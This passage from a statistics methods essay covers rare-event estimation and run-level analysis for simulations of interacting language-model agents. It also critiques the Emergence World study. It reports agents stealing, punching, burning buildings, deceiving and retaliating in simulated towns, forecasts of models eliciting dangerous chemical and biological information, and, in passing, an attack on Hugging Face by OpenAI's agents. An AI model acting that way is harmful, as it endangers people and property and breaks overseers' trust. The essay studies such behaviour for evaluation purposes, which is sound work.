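Branching several continuations from one run saves money because the researcher pays for the shared rounds only once, but the continuations form one cluster. Suppose she runs 30 populations for 50 rounds and continues each of them ten times to round 100. If none of the 300 endings is a collapse, the rule of three appears to give an upper bound of 1% on the probability of collapse. But if the first 50 rounds largely determine whether a population's fund will collapse, its ten endings are nearly the same observation, and the bound is closer to the 9.5% for 30 runs. If she sees no collapses, she can't tell which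 bound is right.

Agents can carry a lot of history into a branch. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, an agent restarted with another agent's accumulated state behaved like the other agent from its next turn on.

Branching is more useful for finding out when a particular run became dangerous. If 2 of 100 continuations from round 40 collapse but 60 of 100 from round 50 do, something in those ten rounds greatly increased the risk. The 60% is the risk for that population at round 50, so it doesn't show how often new populations reach the same state.

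### Precursors

A precursor is a more common event that tends to come before the rare one, so researchers can study it with far fewer runs. For example, if the number of payers falls below 30 in 20% of runs, detecting an increase in that share to 40% takes about 80 runs per condition. Detecting an increase in collapses from 0.1% to 0.2% of runs takes about 23,500.

The comparison is informative about collapses only if a drop is equally likely to turn into a collapse in both conditions. A reminder might prevent harmless drops but not serious ones. To check whether the likelihood is the same, she needs some collapses, which she might get from splitting.

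*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests where to look for precursors. It traces extreme events in three simulated scenarios back to the agents responsible, and finds that a few agents usually accounted for most of the risk. It also measures whether the agents that contribute most to the risk behave least stably. But unstable agents may be just as common in runs without an extreme event, so a researcher who examines only the runs with one can't tell whether instability predicts it.

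### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Researchers can also estimate the rate of an event that hasn't happened yet from the cases that came closest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for single queries to a language model in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest scores approaches one of three types. They assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line when the score is high. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to scores too rare to appear in the test.

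One set of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The researchers tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had used to make them. They also warn that a line through only ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test.

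The method assumes that the test queries and later queries are independent draws from the same distribution. Messages in an interacting population violate this assumption because agents respond to what others wrote earlier in the run. A forecast based on agents tested one at a time could therefore be badly wrong about the population.

Treating the starting state of the whole population as the query fixes this, as long as the researcher draws starting states the same way future deployments will. She then needs the probability of collapse for each starting state. When Jones and colleagues had to measure elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, they took at least 100 answers per query. At 100 runs per starting state, 100 starting states would require 10,000 full runs. If each of those runs instead began from a new starting state, they would have a 95% chance of revealing any event that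 occurs in at least 0.03% of runs, without extrapolation.

An option that needs fewer runs is to give each run a severity score, such as the amount of money missing from the fund, and extrapolate from the highest scores. The excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter ξ determines how quickly large values become rare. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a series of checks for such estimates.

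A small error in ξ can change the conclusion. Suppose 10% of runs exceed the threshold, and a disaster means exceeding it by at least five times the distribution's scale parameter. If ξ is 0.2, the disaster occurs in 0.31% of runs. If ξ is 0, it occurs in 0.07%, and if ξ is −0.2, it can't occur. Thirty runs would provide about three values above the threshold, far too few to tell these possibilities apart.

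Even a good fit can mispredict a rare event if the population behaves differently past some threshold. For example, if agents tolerate a few free riders but all stop paying once they see twenty, ordinary variation in payments is little help in estimating the risk of collapse.

### Provoking an event and estimating its frequency

A researcher who only wants to know whether a collapse is possible should try to cause one. She can add a miserly agent, feed the agents false news or search for prompts that make them quarrel. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes such interventions as better suited to exploring rare failures than many runs under normal conditions. They can also show that her set-up can produce a collapse and that her scoring rule detects it, which makes a later set of runs without collapses more convincing.

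Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish exploring rare events (studying what they are like) from estimating their statistics. The two goals require different ways of choosing runs. For example, *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) uses earlier results to choose each new test scenario, aiming to find as many serious failures as possible within a fixed budget, so the share of its tests that fail reflects how well the search works rather than how often an agent would fail in use.

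Suppose the researcher plants a miser in 20 populations and 12 of them collapse. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of collapse with a miser is 36% to 81%. If she knows that 1% of ordinary populations contain a miser, she can multiply the interval by 1% to estimate that misers cause a collapse in roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of ordinary runs. This is importance sampling again, and the estimate leaves out collapses with other causes. If she doesn't know how common misers are, she can't estimate the ordinary rate from the 12 collapses.

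A deliberate search can also mislead researchers about what is possible in practice. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for a behaviour can turn up examples too rare to matter, and miss common ones if researchers search in the wrong place. An intervention may even create a situation that the system could never reach by itself. For example, if a researcher removes all mention of a theft from the agents' memories but leaves the money missing, the agents' reaction shows how they handle an unexplained loss, which may never occur in a normal run.

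Representative tests seem to predict how often an event occurs better than deliberately difficult ones, though the evidence comes from single models rather than populations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which compared predictions with the rates observed after release, replaying a sample of real traffic was more accurate than using challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. Overall, replaying traffic was not significantly better than assuming that the previous rate would continue (p = 0.66). *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of this kind lose resolution when an event is rare enough. Any direct sample of size k has the same limit once 3/k is larger than the rate of interest.

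## Analysing the results at the level of the run

A researcher who has done enough separate runs can still lose their benefit by analysing each agent as an independent observation. The simplest safeguard is to reduce each run to one number and compare those numbers between conditions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends this as the default, even for experiments that record millions of events per run. More elaborate methods keep the individual agents in the analysis, but some are unreliable when there are few runs.

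### Choosing the number

A run can be summarised in several reasonable ways that measure different things. For the common fund, the researcher could use the share of agents who pay in the last round, the average share over all rounds, or the slope of a line fitted through the rounds. A population that starts generous and ends selfish has a middling average and a steep downward slope. If every population ends with either nearly everybody or nearly nobody paying, an average of 50% across populations describes none of them. The researcher should then record which of the two outcomes each run reached and compare the counts of runs with Fisher's exact test.

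The researcher should choose one main summary before seeing the results. Testing five unrelated summaries at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

If runs differ in size, the researcher has to decide how much weight to give each one. Averaging the run averages gives every run the same weight, while pooling all the agents gives larger runs more. When all runs have the same number of agents, the two estimates are identical, and treating agents as independent observations distorts only the estimated uncertainty.

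### A permutation test by hand

Suppose the researcher does four new runs with the reminder and four without it, each with 50 agents, and counts the agents who pay.

| Condition | Payers in each run | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder | 39, 32, 28, 23 | 30.5 |
| No reminder | 30, 25, 20, 18 | 23.25 |

The difference is 7.25 payers, or 14.5 percentage points. The four runs with the reminder were chosen at random from the eight, and there are 70 ways to make that choice. If the reminder has no effect, each run would have had the same number of payers under either condition, so the difference can be recalculated for each of the 70 choices. The p-value is the share of these choices that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

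The four runs with the reminder have 122 payers in total, so she looks for every set of four runs with 122 or more:

- 39, 32, 30, 28 (129 payers)
- 39, 32, 30, 25 (126)
- 39, 32, 30, 23 (124)
- 39, 32, 28, 25 (124)
- 39, 32, 28, 23 (122, the actual result)
- 39, 30, 28, 25 (122)

Swapping the two conditions in each of these divisions gives an equally large difference in the other direction, which brings the total to 12. The two-sided p-value is therefore 12/70, or 0.17.

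A standard test on the 400 agents compares 122 payers out of 200 with 93 out of 200 and gives a p-value of 0.004. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is only about 0.04, but with 50 agents per run the design effect is about 3, so the agent-level standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.7.

The same test can produce a confidence interval. The researcher subtracts a constant from the number of payers in every run with the reminder and repeats the test. The interval contains every constant that the test does not reject at the 5% level. With four runs per condition, the test rejects only when the two conditions do not overlap. They still overlap for any constant between −7 and 21 payers, so the interval runs from −14 to 42 percentage points. A t-test on the eight run averages gives a narrower interval, from −7 to 36 points, and a p-value of 0.14, but it assumes that the averages are normally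 distributed.

The permutation test relies on the random assignment of runs to conditions, so a researcher who randomised within blocks should shuffle the labels only within blocks. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that permutation tests are not exact when treatment was not random or when treated groups differ systematically from the others. They also cite a reanalysis of 53 randomised experiments in which many effects reported as significant lost significance under a permutation test.

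In one check by Zheng and colleagues, the p-value depended heavily on whether the analysis counted agents or runs. They switched off the software that turned conversations into structured memories, to see whether it was causing the drift in questionnaire answers. In the grant scenario, average drift was 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19 in three runs with briefs and conversation, and 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69 in three runs with neither. Treating each agent as an independent observation gives a p-value of 0.00000006. The exact test on runs gives 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs per condition, and an ordinary t-test on the six run averages gives about 0.01. Zheng and colleagues rightly base their inference on the exact test and call this result exploratory.

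### Sixty-four agents from eight runs

They did not apply the same rule to peer prediction. After the conversations, each agent predicted how members of its own group and of the other group would divide the budget, which gave it one error score for each group. In the grant scenario, the average error was 4.18 percentage points for the agent's own group and 7.10 for the other. In the company scenario, the averages were 3.25 and 6.15.

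Zheng and colleagues tested these differences with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. They entered all 64 agents and report p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the grant scenario, but those agents came from eight runs. If a group of four settles on one way to divide the money, its members become easy for each other to predict, so their four small prediction errors are largely the same observation.

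Averaging the differences within each run leaves eight numbers. The smallest p-value a one-sided signed-rank test can give with eight numbers is 1/2⁸, or about 0.004, when all of them are positive. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a run-level test.

The advantage may well be real, since a p-value of 0.004 would still be significant. The mistake matters more for the runs with conversation but no briefs. In those runs, the advantage in the grant scenario was only 0.69 points, with a p-value of 0.049 from 40 agents. Those agents came from five runs, so a run-level test would be significant only if all five showed the advantage.

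### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model keeps every agent in the data and adds a term for the run:

yᵣᵢ = α + βTᵣ + bᵣ + eᵣᵢ

Here yᵣᵢ is the outcome of agent i in run r, and Tᵣ is 1 if the run had the reminder and 0 otherwise. β is the reminder's effect, bᵣ is a random shift shared by every agent in the run, and eᵣᵢ is the agent's own deviation. The model estimates both β and the variance of bᵣ. When the researcher assigns whole runs of equal size to conditions, the estimate of β is the difference between the two conditions' averages of the run means, the same as in the simple analysis.

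It becomes useful when the design has more structure, such as several runs in each of several scenarios, or runs of very different sizes. It can also adjust for differences between agents, such as their personas, but the gain is often small. In the invented data, removing all the variation within runs would reduce the variance of the run averages by only about a third.

The model estimates the variance between runs poorly when there are few of them. If the true ICC were 0.01 in an experiment with four runs of 50 agents per condition, a standard fitting method would estimate it as zero about a third of the time. The analysis would then be the same as if the agents were independent. Software can also use the normal threshold of 1.96 standard errors, as though the variance were known. With eight runs in total, this alone raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 10%. The researcher should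 choose a method that bases the degrees of freedom on the number of runs.

The model above also assumes that events in a run affect every agent equally. MacKinnon and colleagues consider this almost certainly too simple, since a teacher's quality, for example, can affect some pupils more than others. A persuasive message can likewise sway only some agents. Unequal effects do little harm when runs are the same size and all agents in a run share the same condition. If the condition varies within runs, the model should include a random slope, which lets the condition's effect differ from run to run. Otherwise the standard error will leave out that variation.

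### Cluster-robust errors and the wild bootstrap

Cluster-robust standard errors require no assumption about how agents in a run resemble each other. To calculate them, statistical software takes each agent's residual, which is its distance from the average of its condition, adds up the residuals within each run, and squares each total. Because it adds before squaring, any correlation within a run affects the standard error.

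With few runs, the variance estimate is too small because each condition's average is computed from those same runs and so lies closer to them than the true average does. With four runs per condition, the squared totals are on average only three quarters as large as they should be. The most common version, CV1, multiplies them by G/(G − 1), where G is the total number of runs. For eight runs this factor is 8/7, which still leaves the variance a seventh too small. Even with a threshold from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, the false-positive rate is about 7%.

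CR2, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV2, rescales the residuals to undo this shrinkage. If all runs are the same size and each condition gets the same number of whole runs, CR2 with its usual degrees-of-freedom correction gives exactly the same result as a t-test on run averages. A third version, CV3, leaves out one run at a time and measures how much the estimate changes, and it tends to be conservative.

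The wild cluster bootstrap keeps the CV1 standard error but replaces the threshold with one from simulated data:

1. Assume that the reminder has no effect, and calculate one average for all the runs together.
2. Toss a coin for each run. On heads, keep its agents' deviations from that average. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Calculate the t-statistic for the simulated data.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated t-statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

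Eight coin flips have only 256 possible outcomes, so the researcher can compute the t-statistic for every one. In the invented data, 34 of the 256 outcomes give a t-statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 34/256, or about 0.13.

| Analysis of the invented data | Standard error (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents counted as independent | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| CV1 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
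| Wild cluster bootstrap | 8.0 | 0.13 |
| CR2, or t-test on run averages | 8.6 | 0.14 |
| CV3 | 9.3 | 0.16 |
| Exact permutation test | none | 0.17 |

The choice among the last five matters much less than the choice between agents and runs.

MacKinnon and colleagues found a similar pattern in survey data on American teenagers. They invented laws that never existed, assigned them at random to between 15 and 35 states, and tested for an effect at the 5% level. Treating the teenagers as independent produced a false positive 42% to 62% of the time. Clustering by state and year, which resembles treating each round of a run as a separate unit, still produced one 25% to 32% of the time with CV1. Clustering by state reduced the rate to 7% to 10% with CV1, and 5% to 7% with CV3 or the wild bootstrap. A researcher with many runs of one configuration can do the same check by repeatedly assigning an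 invented condition to a random half of them and counting how often her analysis finds an effect.

No fixed number of clusters makes these methods safe. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, CV1 can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in others. In one of the worst cases, a single cluster contained half the data, and the false-positive rate approached 50% with 201 clusters. A researcher could create this kind of imbalance by adding one population of 10,000 agents to a set of small ones and analysing the agents together.

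They recommend routinely using CV3 and the wild bootstrap. However, according to *Randomization Inference* (2024), when there are few clusters, the wild bootstrap appears to be valid only if the clusters have rather similar covariates. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) adds that the wild bootstrap performs worse with many control variables and becomes unreliable when very few clusters receive the treatment.

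### Resampling whole runs

For a summary with no convenient formula, such as the median time to agreement, the researcher can use an ordinary bootstrap. She draws four runs with replacement from the four in each condition, recalculates the difference between conditions, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. She has to draw whole runs because drawing individual agents would destroy the correlation she needs to account for.

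This interval is too narrow with four runs per condition. The variance of the resampled averages is only three quarters of what it should be, and the method does not adjust for the small number of runs. If the run averages are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval for the difference misses the true value about 14% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues' company scenario includes such a comparison, between eight runs with briefs and conversation and three runs with neither. The bootstrap interval for the difference in drift is 0.22 to 1.08, which excludes zero, but the exact permutation test gives a p-value of 0.0545. The exact test is more reliable here because one group has only three runs.

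### Why a random effect cannot replace a second run

None of these methods can make up for having only one run per condition. In the mixed-effects model, the difference between the two run averages is β + b₁ − b₂, plus a term from averaging the agents' own deviations. All agents in a run share the same b, so adding more agents gives no information about how much b varies between runs. Two run averages are too few to estimate the overall level, the effect, and the variance between runs.

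The software may still print an answer. Maximum likelihood estimation attributes the whole gap between the two runs to β and estimates the variance between runs as exactly zero. The p-value is then about as small as if the researcher had counted agents as independent observations, even though the output lists a random effect for run. Under restricted maximum likelihood, another common method, every value of the variance between runs fits equally well, so the program may give a warning or report its starting value.

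Cluster-robust standard errors fail in a related way when only one run has the treatment, even if there are many control runs. The fitted average for the treatment is then that run's average, so the run's residuals add up to zero and contribute nothing to the standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues say that the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. The wild bootstrap usually errs in the opposite direction and almost never detects an effect. Leaving out each run in turn is a quick way to check for the problem. If removing a run makes the comparison impossible, that run's condition has no replication.

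### Conditions assigned inside a population

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to treat agents in the same population differently, such as to learn whether a reminder affects only the agents that receive it or others as well. The direct effect is how much a reminder changes the agent that receives it, with the other agents' treatment held fixed. The spillover effect is how much reminders to other agents change an agent whose own treatment stays the same.

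Each agent's outcome may depend on everybody's treatment, so the analyst first has to simplify. Aronow and Samii, in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2017), do this with an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts all possible treatment assignments into a few kinds of exposure for each agent. If the treatment is a reminder and agents talk over a fixed network, the rule might use four kinds: the agent and at least one contact have the reminder, only the agent has it, only one or more contacts have it, or none of them has it. The analyst then assumes that nothing else about the assignment affects the agent's outcome.

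Agents don't all have the same chance of each exposure. Suppose every agent gets the reminder with probability 1/2. The chance that neither an agent nor any of its contacts gets it is 1 in 4 for an agent with one contact and 1 in 2,048 for an agent with ten. A plain average over agents with no exposure would therefore mostly describe agents with few contacts. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each agent by one over the probability of the exposure it received. If some of these probabilities are tiny, a few agents dominate the estimate.

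The mapping can also be wrong. If agents pass the reminder on, after a few rounds it may reach agents whose contacts were not originally given it. These agents are still counted as unexposed, so the estimated spillover will usually be too small. When all the agents read the same chat room, they are all exposed to the reminders given to others, so a single population has no unexposed agents for comparison.

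Two-stage randomisation, which Hudgens and Halloran analysed for vaccines, solves this by using several populations. The researcher first assigns whole populations at random to a high or a low share of reminders. She then picks at random which agents in each population receive one. Suppose she gives the reminder to 80% of the agents in ten populations and 20% in another ten, with these results:

| Share with the reminder | Payment rate of reminded agents | Payment rate of other agents |
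| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 70% | 58% |
| 20% | 55% | 40% |

The direct effect is 12 percentage points when most agents have the reminder and 15 when few do. The spillover to agents without a reminder is 58 − 40 = 18 points. The total effect of moving an agent from having no reminder in a low-share population to having one in a high-share population is 30 points, the sum of 12 and 18. An experiment that compared agents with and without a reminder inside one population would have measured only the direct effect and missed the spillover, which is the larger part of the total.

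The run remains the unit of analysis. To estimate the spillover, the researcher averages the payments of agents without the reminder in each population, then compares the ten averages from one group of populations with the ten from the other. To estimate the direct effect, she calculates the difference in average payment between agents with and without the reminder in each population, then analyses the 20 differences.

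A single population can support a narrower claim. If the researcher assigned reminders to individual agents at random, she can shuffle the treatment labels among them to test whether the reminders affected any agent. This test is valid even though the agents interact, because if the reminders do nothing, the outcomes don't depend on who received them. A significant result shows that the reminders had an effect in that population, but not how much of the effect was direct.

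A single run also doesn't show how large the effect would be in other runs. If everybody already pays because of an early proposal, a reminder can't get more agents to pay. Suppose the direct effect has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs. With 5,000 agents, the researcher could measure the effect in one run to within about 3 points. But that figure could easily be 16 points away from the average effect over many runs, and the researcher couldn't tell from that run alone.

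### What to report

MacKinnon and colleagues consider it essential to report the number of clusters, and more important than reporting the number of observations. For experiments with interacting agents, a reader needs the following:

- the number of runs in each condition and the number of agents per run, including the range if it varies
- the unit that each test used, stated separately for every p-value, since one secondary test can differ from the rest
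- the result of every run, as a dot in a plot or a row in a table
- the ICC with its interval, and how it was estimated
- the runs that crashed, timed out or were left out, with the condition and the reason for each

Showing each run's result lets readers redo the analysis. Zheng and colleagues list the average drift of each run in their main comparisons, so anyone can repeat the exact test. Plotting the runs also shows patterns that an average hides, such as populations that split into two clusters. A plot of the eight invented runs would show that the conditions overlap and that much of the difference between them comes from the population with 39 payers. Without that run, the estimated effect falls from 14.5 to 8.8 percentage points.

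The ICC is mainly useful for planning later experiments. In the invented data, its 95% interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.22, so reporting 0.04 alone would suggest far more precision than eight runs provide.

Researchers should report how many runs they excluded and the rule they used to exclude them. Zheng and colleagues report that they aborted two incomplete runs of the solo-writing condition for operational reasons and restarted all ten under a new schedule. For their additional models, they used the last complete attempt in each planned slot and kept the other complete attempts on record. This kind of rule is safe only if the decision to try again did not depend on the result. A public record of every attempt lets others check that.

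## Judging a study that has only one population per condition

When a study reports one run per condition, no analysis can show how much runs of the same configuration differ. Readers must then work out which conclusions depend on that variation. A simulation of five small towns, covered by several news outlets in 2026, is a useful example because its researchers published a lot of detail about each town.

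### Five towns, one published run of each

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation by their employer, the startup Emergence AI. It had five towns, each with ten language-model agents that lived there for about 15 days. The agents had jobs such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and more than 120 tools for actions such as voting on laws, writing blogs, paying each other, punching, stealing and burning buildings. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. All five towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed those four models.

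The company's announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives the number of crimes in each town, and the paper gives the number of survivors.

| Model | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixture of the four | 352 | 3 |

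Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times and show one representative run of each. They don't say how many times they ran each one, what happened in the other runs, or how they chose the representative ones, and they released logs only for those. They report that the numbers varied between runs but that each town's qualitative behaviour was consistent.

That remark could be stronger evidence than any of the counts, but it is hard to assess. It presumably rests on the researchers' own judgement, and they labelled the published runs loosely. They define "collapse" as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but only Grok's town has the label. They reserve "dysfunction" for towns whose population is intact, but they gave that label to the GPT-5-mini town, where all the agents died. Two runs with the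 same label could easily have ended very differently.

Some of the counts disagree too. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the crimes in the paper's agent-by-agent table add up to 237. The same table lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, while an appendix gives 56.

In their limitations section, Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about model rankings and ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations. But when they define their crime measure, they write that a high count under identical rules indicates that the tendency to coerce comes from the model and not from the environment. Emergence AI also suggests that highly creative agents "may be structurally predisposed" to instability, then immediately denies making causal claims about the models.

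News reports used the towns to rank the models. Angelo (2026) ran under the headline *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* called Claude "the star student" and said Grok "chose violence". Gizmodo wrote that Grok had achieved basically the worst of all worlds.

Even just to describe these five runs, the ranking depends on how crime is measured. Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, so both had roughly 45 crimes a day. Violations made up 5.3% of all actions in Gemini's town and 4.6% in Grok's.

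A second version followed in September. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven towns that ran for 16 days, with shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Barkley mentions no repeat of the May conditions. Towns with added shocks can't serve as repeats of the earlier ones because their configuration is different.

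### Why 683 crimes are not 683 observations

Crimes in a town provoke other crimes. In Grok's town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which punched back in the same minute. An hour later Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora. By the end of the first day five agents had committed violations, and the retaliation continued for as long as the town lasted.

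Suppose each crime provokes n others on average, where n is below 1. One unprovoked crime then leads to an average of 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n), crimes in total, including itself. If unprovoked crimes happen independently and the number each crime provokes follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of a town's total is 1/(1 − n)² times its mean, whereas for independent crimes it would equal the mean. With n = 0.9, each unprovoked crime leads to an average of ten in total, and the variance is 100 times as large. A town that averages 683 crimes would have a standard deviation of 261 between runs, compared with 26 for independent crimes.

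The gap between Gemini's town and the mixed town is 331 crimes. If both configurations had the same true average and the crimes were independent, that gap would be about ten standard errors. With n = 0.9, it would be about one standard error. Nobody knows the real value of n, and it is hard to estimate from one town because a week when crime rises across the whole town looks much like a chain of retaliation.

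This calculation can't explain the absence of crime in Claude's town, because a configuration that averages hundreds of crimes, counting both unprovoked and provoked ones, would almost never produce none. But towns may have a tipping point. If a population settles early on whether violence is acceptable, as other populations have settled on a name, two runs of the same configuration could end with 0 and 683 crimes. If half of all runs became violent, a pair of runs would differ this way half the time.

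It would still be surprising if models from four companies behaved identically here, and the unpublished runs may well show that they don't. But we can't tell from the published towns how much of each difference comes from the model, because every town with a new model also had a new history.

Publishing the other runs would help a great deal and wouldn't require any new ones. Even with just two runs per condition, the ten runs could be paired in 945 ways. If the model made no difference, each of these pairings would be equally likely to be the one that puts runs of the same model together. So if pairing the runs by model matched similar runs better than any other pairing, on a measure chosen beforehand, the p-value would be 1/945, or about 0.001. That would establish that the choice of model matters. Ranking two particular models would take more runs, since an exact two-sided test can't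 reach the 5% level with fewer than four runs of each.

### One town with two explanations

Akkil and colleagues also compare how each model behaved in the mixed town and among copies of itself. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, which the researchers attribute to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority". Claude agents' rate rose from zero in their own town to 0.04% in the mixed one. The researchers attribute this to bad influence, and elsewhere describe the Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority", although the mixed town is the same in both cases. With only one run, a researcher can find an influence that would explain a change in either direction.

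The roles differed as well. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were an intelligence specialist, a scientist and an engineer, whereas the Grok-only town had all ten roles. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns, over many runs.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's table for the mixed town, while the third, Anchor, committed three. According to SAN, Flora and Mira had labelled each other romantic partners and then reinforced each other's behaviour as the town fell apart. One couple therefore accounts for most of Gemini's high figure in this town, and nobody knows how often such a couple would form if the experiment were repeated.

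The number of crimes in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour became saturated or that the agents developed restraint. They treat this pattern as the main evidence that agents influence each other's norms. Emergence AI mentions a simpler possible explanation, which is that seven of the ten agents had died by then.

### What a single town can establish

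One run can prove that a behavior is possible in its configuration, which is enough to refute a claim that the behavior never happens. In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, so it is false that Claude agents never steal in this environment.

The log helps explain why the thefts happened. Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library, each twice. On the tenth day, before the thefts, Kade sent Flora a threat that listed the fires. The order of events, the choice of victim and the wording of the threat all point to retaliation. Accident investigators rely on this kind of evidence. It doesn't require a second run, but an agent's stated reason is not always the real one.

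Akkil and colleagues interpret the episode as "normative drift", in which an agent takes on the norms of those around it. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker. Kade stole only from the agent that had burned its home, which doesn't suggest that it had come to accept theft in general. They also point out that Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in Claude's own town, compared with three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At the mixed town's rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average and none about 26% of the time. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the three violations as independent when they were parts of one quarrel.

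A single run can also suggest hypotheses. Akkil and colleagues propose that the first week of a town's life may predict how it ends. If so, operators could intervene early. Their five towns can't test this, because with only five outcomes, many early measurements will separate them by chance. Grok's town was also dead before the week was over. A fair test would fix the prediction rule using these towns and apply it to new ones.

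Rates, rankings and average treatment effects describe what would happen across many runs, so one town can't support them. Kade's theft happened in one run out of one, which gives a 95% interval for its frequency of 2.5% to 100%. Claude's town had no crime, but after one run without a crime, the 95% upper bound on the frequency of such runs is still 95%. A reader who accepts the report that unpublished runs were consistent can be more confident, but can't say how much more without knowing how many there were.

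### The dispute over single experiments

Ecologists have argued for decades about how much one large experiment can show. In *Logic of Experiments in Ecology* (2001), Lauri Oksanen argued that the right scale matters more than replication. If a theory is about whole landscapes, twenty small enclosures may give a precise answer to the wrong question, and other researchers can later repeat a large experiment elsewhere. He also argued that a prediction about all systems of some kind must hold for any one of them, so an experimenter can test it by taking two systems and choosing at random which one to treat. He considered replication necessary only when background noise could plausibly explain the result.

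Hurlbert replied in 2004 that Oksanen had misrepresented him. His 1984 article had accepted that an experiment without replicates may be the best or only option when the systems are very large, when replication costs too much, or when the researcher expects a very large effect. The two do disagree about statistics, since Oksanen wanted inferential tests in every experiment. A test on many samples from two lakes can show that the lakes differ, but not that the treatment is the reason. Similarly, Gemini's town clearly had more crime than Claude's, but that doesn't show that the model was the reason.

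Oksanen's logic works when a prediction allows no exceptions, as with the Claude agent that stole. But most claims about language-model agents concern tendencies. Oksanen also makes an exception for background noise, which applies to any population whose history depends heavily on chance. A prediction that one town will have more crime than another comes true half the time by luck.

A more demanding prediction can be informative even with one run per condition. Suppose Akkil and colleagues had predicted, before starting, how their five towns would rank by number of crimes. There are 120 possible orders, so if the model made no difference, the chance of predicting the right one would be 1/120, or 0.8%, however strongly the agents in each town affected each other. This test is valid because it treats each town as one observation. The paper contains no such prediction, and an order found afterwards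 is much weaker evidence, because the towns had to finish in some order. Even a correct prediction would not show how often the same order would recur if the experiment were repeated.

In *Pseudoreplication Is a Pseudoproblem* (2009), Schank and Koehnle argue that critics of pseudoreplication confuse statistical independence with physical separation, and that researchers can often model correlated data. Hurlbert answered that pseudoreplication comes from misidentifying the experimental unit.

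Schank and Koehnle are right that contact doesn't guarantee correlation and that statistical models can handle correlated agents, but a model can't estimate the variance between runs from one run per condition. A researcher can sometimes take an estimate of that variance from elsewhere. If the number of crimes in earlier runs of similar towns had a standard deviation of 100, the gap of 500 between Gemini's town and Grok's would be about 3.5 standard errors. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the new towns vary as much as the old ones.

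Davies and Gray (2015) defend natural experiments, such as a fire at the only monitored site. They report that reviewers often reject such work for pseudoreplication, even when its authors define their claims narrowly and acknowledge the limits. Their argument also applies to events that nobody can rerun under the same conditions, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's account of that attack is valuable even though it describes a single case.

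Simulated towns are easier to repeat than landscapes. The five towns ran in parallel and produced 70,489 logged actions, or about 14,000 each. Running every condition four more times would take four times as much computing again, but with enough capacity all the runs could take place in the same fortnight. Akkil and colleagues say they chose cheaper models because of the expense. The expense is still a reason to test fewer conditions, and five runs of each of two models would have been better evidence about those models than one run of each of five towns.

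Oksanen's warning about scale also applies to saving money by shortening runs. Week-long runs would have missed both Kade's theft and the first deception that an automated classifier flagged in Claude's town, since each happened on the tenth day.

Some configurations become impossible to repeat because companies withdraw old models. Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest successor when that happens, but a run with a successor uses a new configuration. Researchers should therefore repeat their runs while the model is still available.

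### Designs for a population that nobody can repeat

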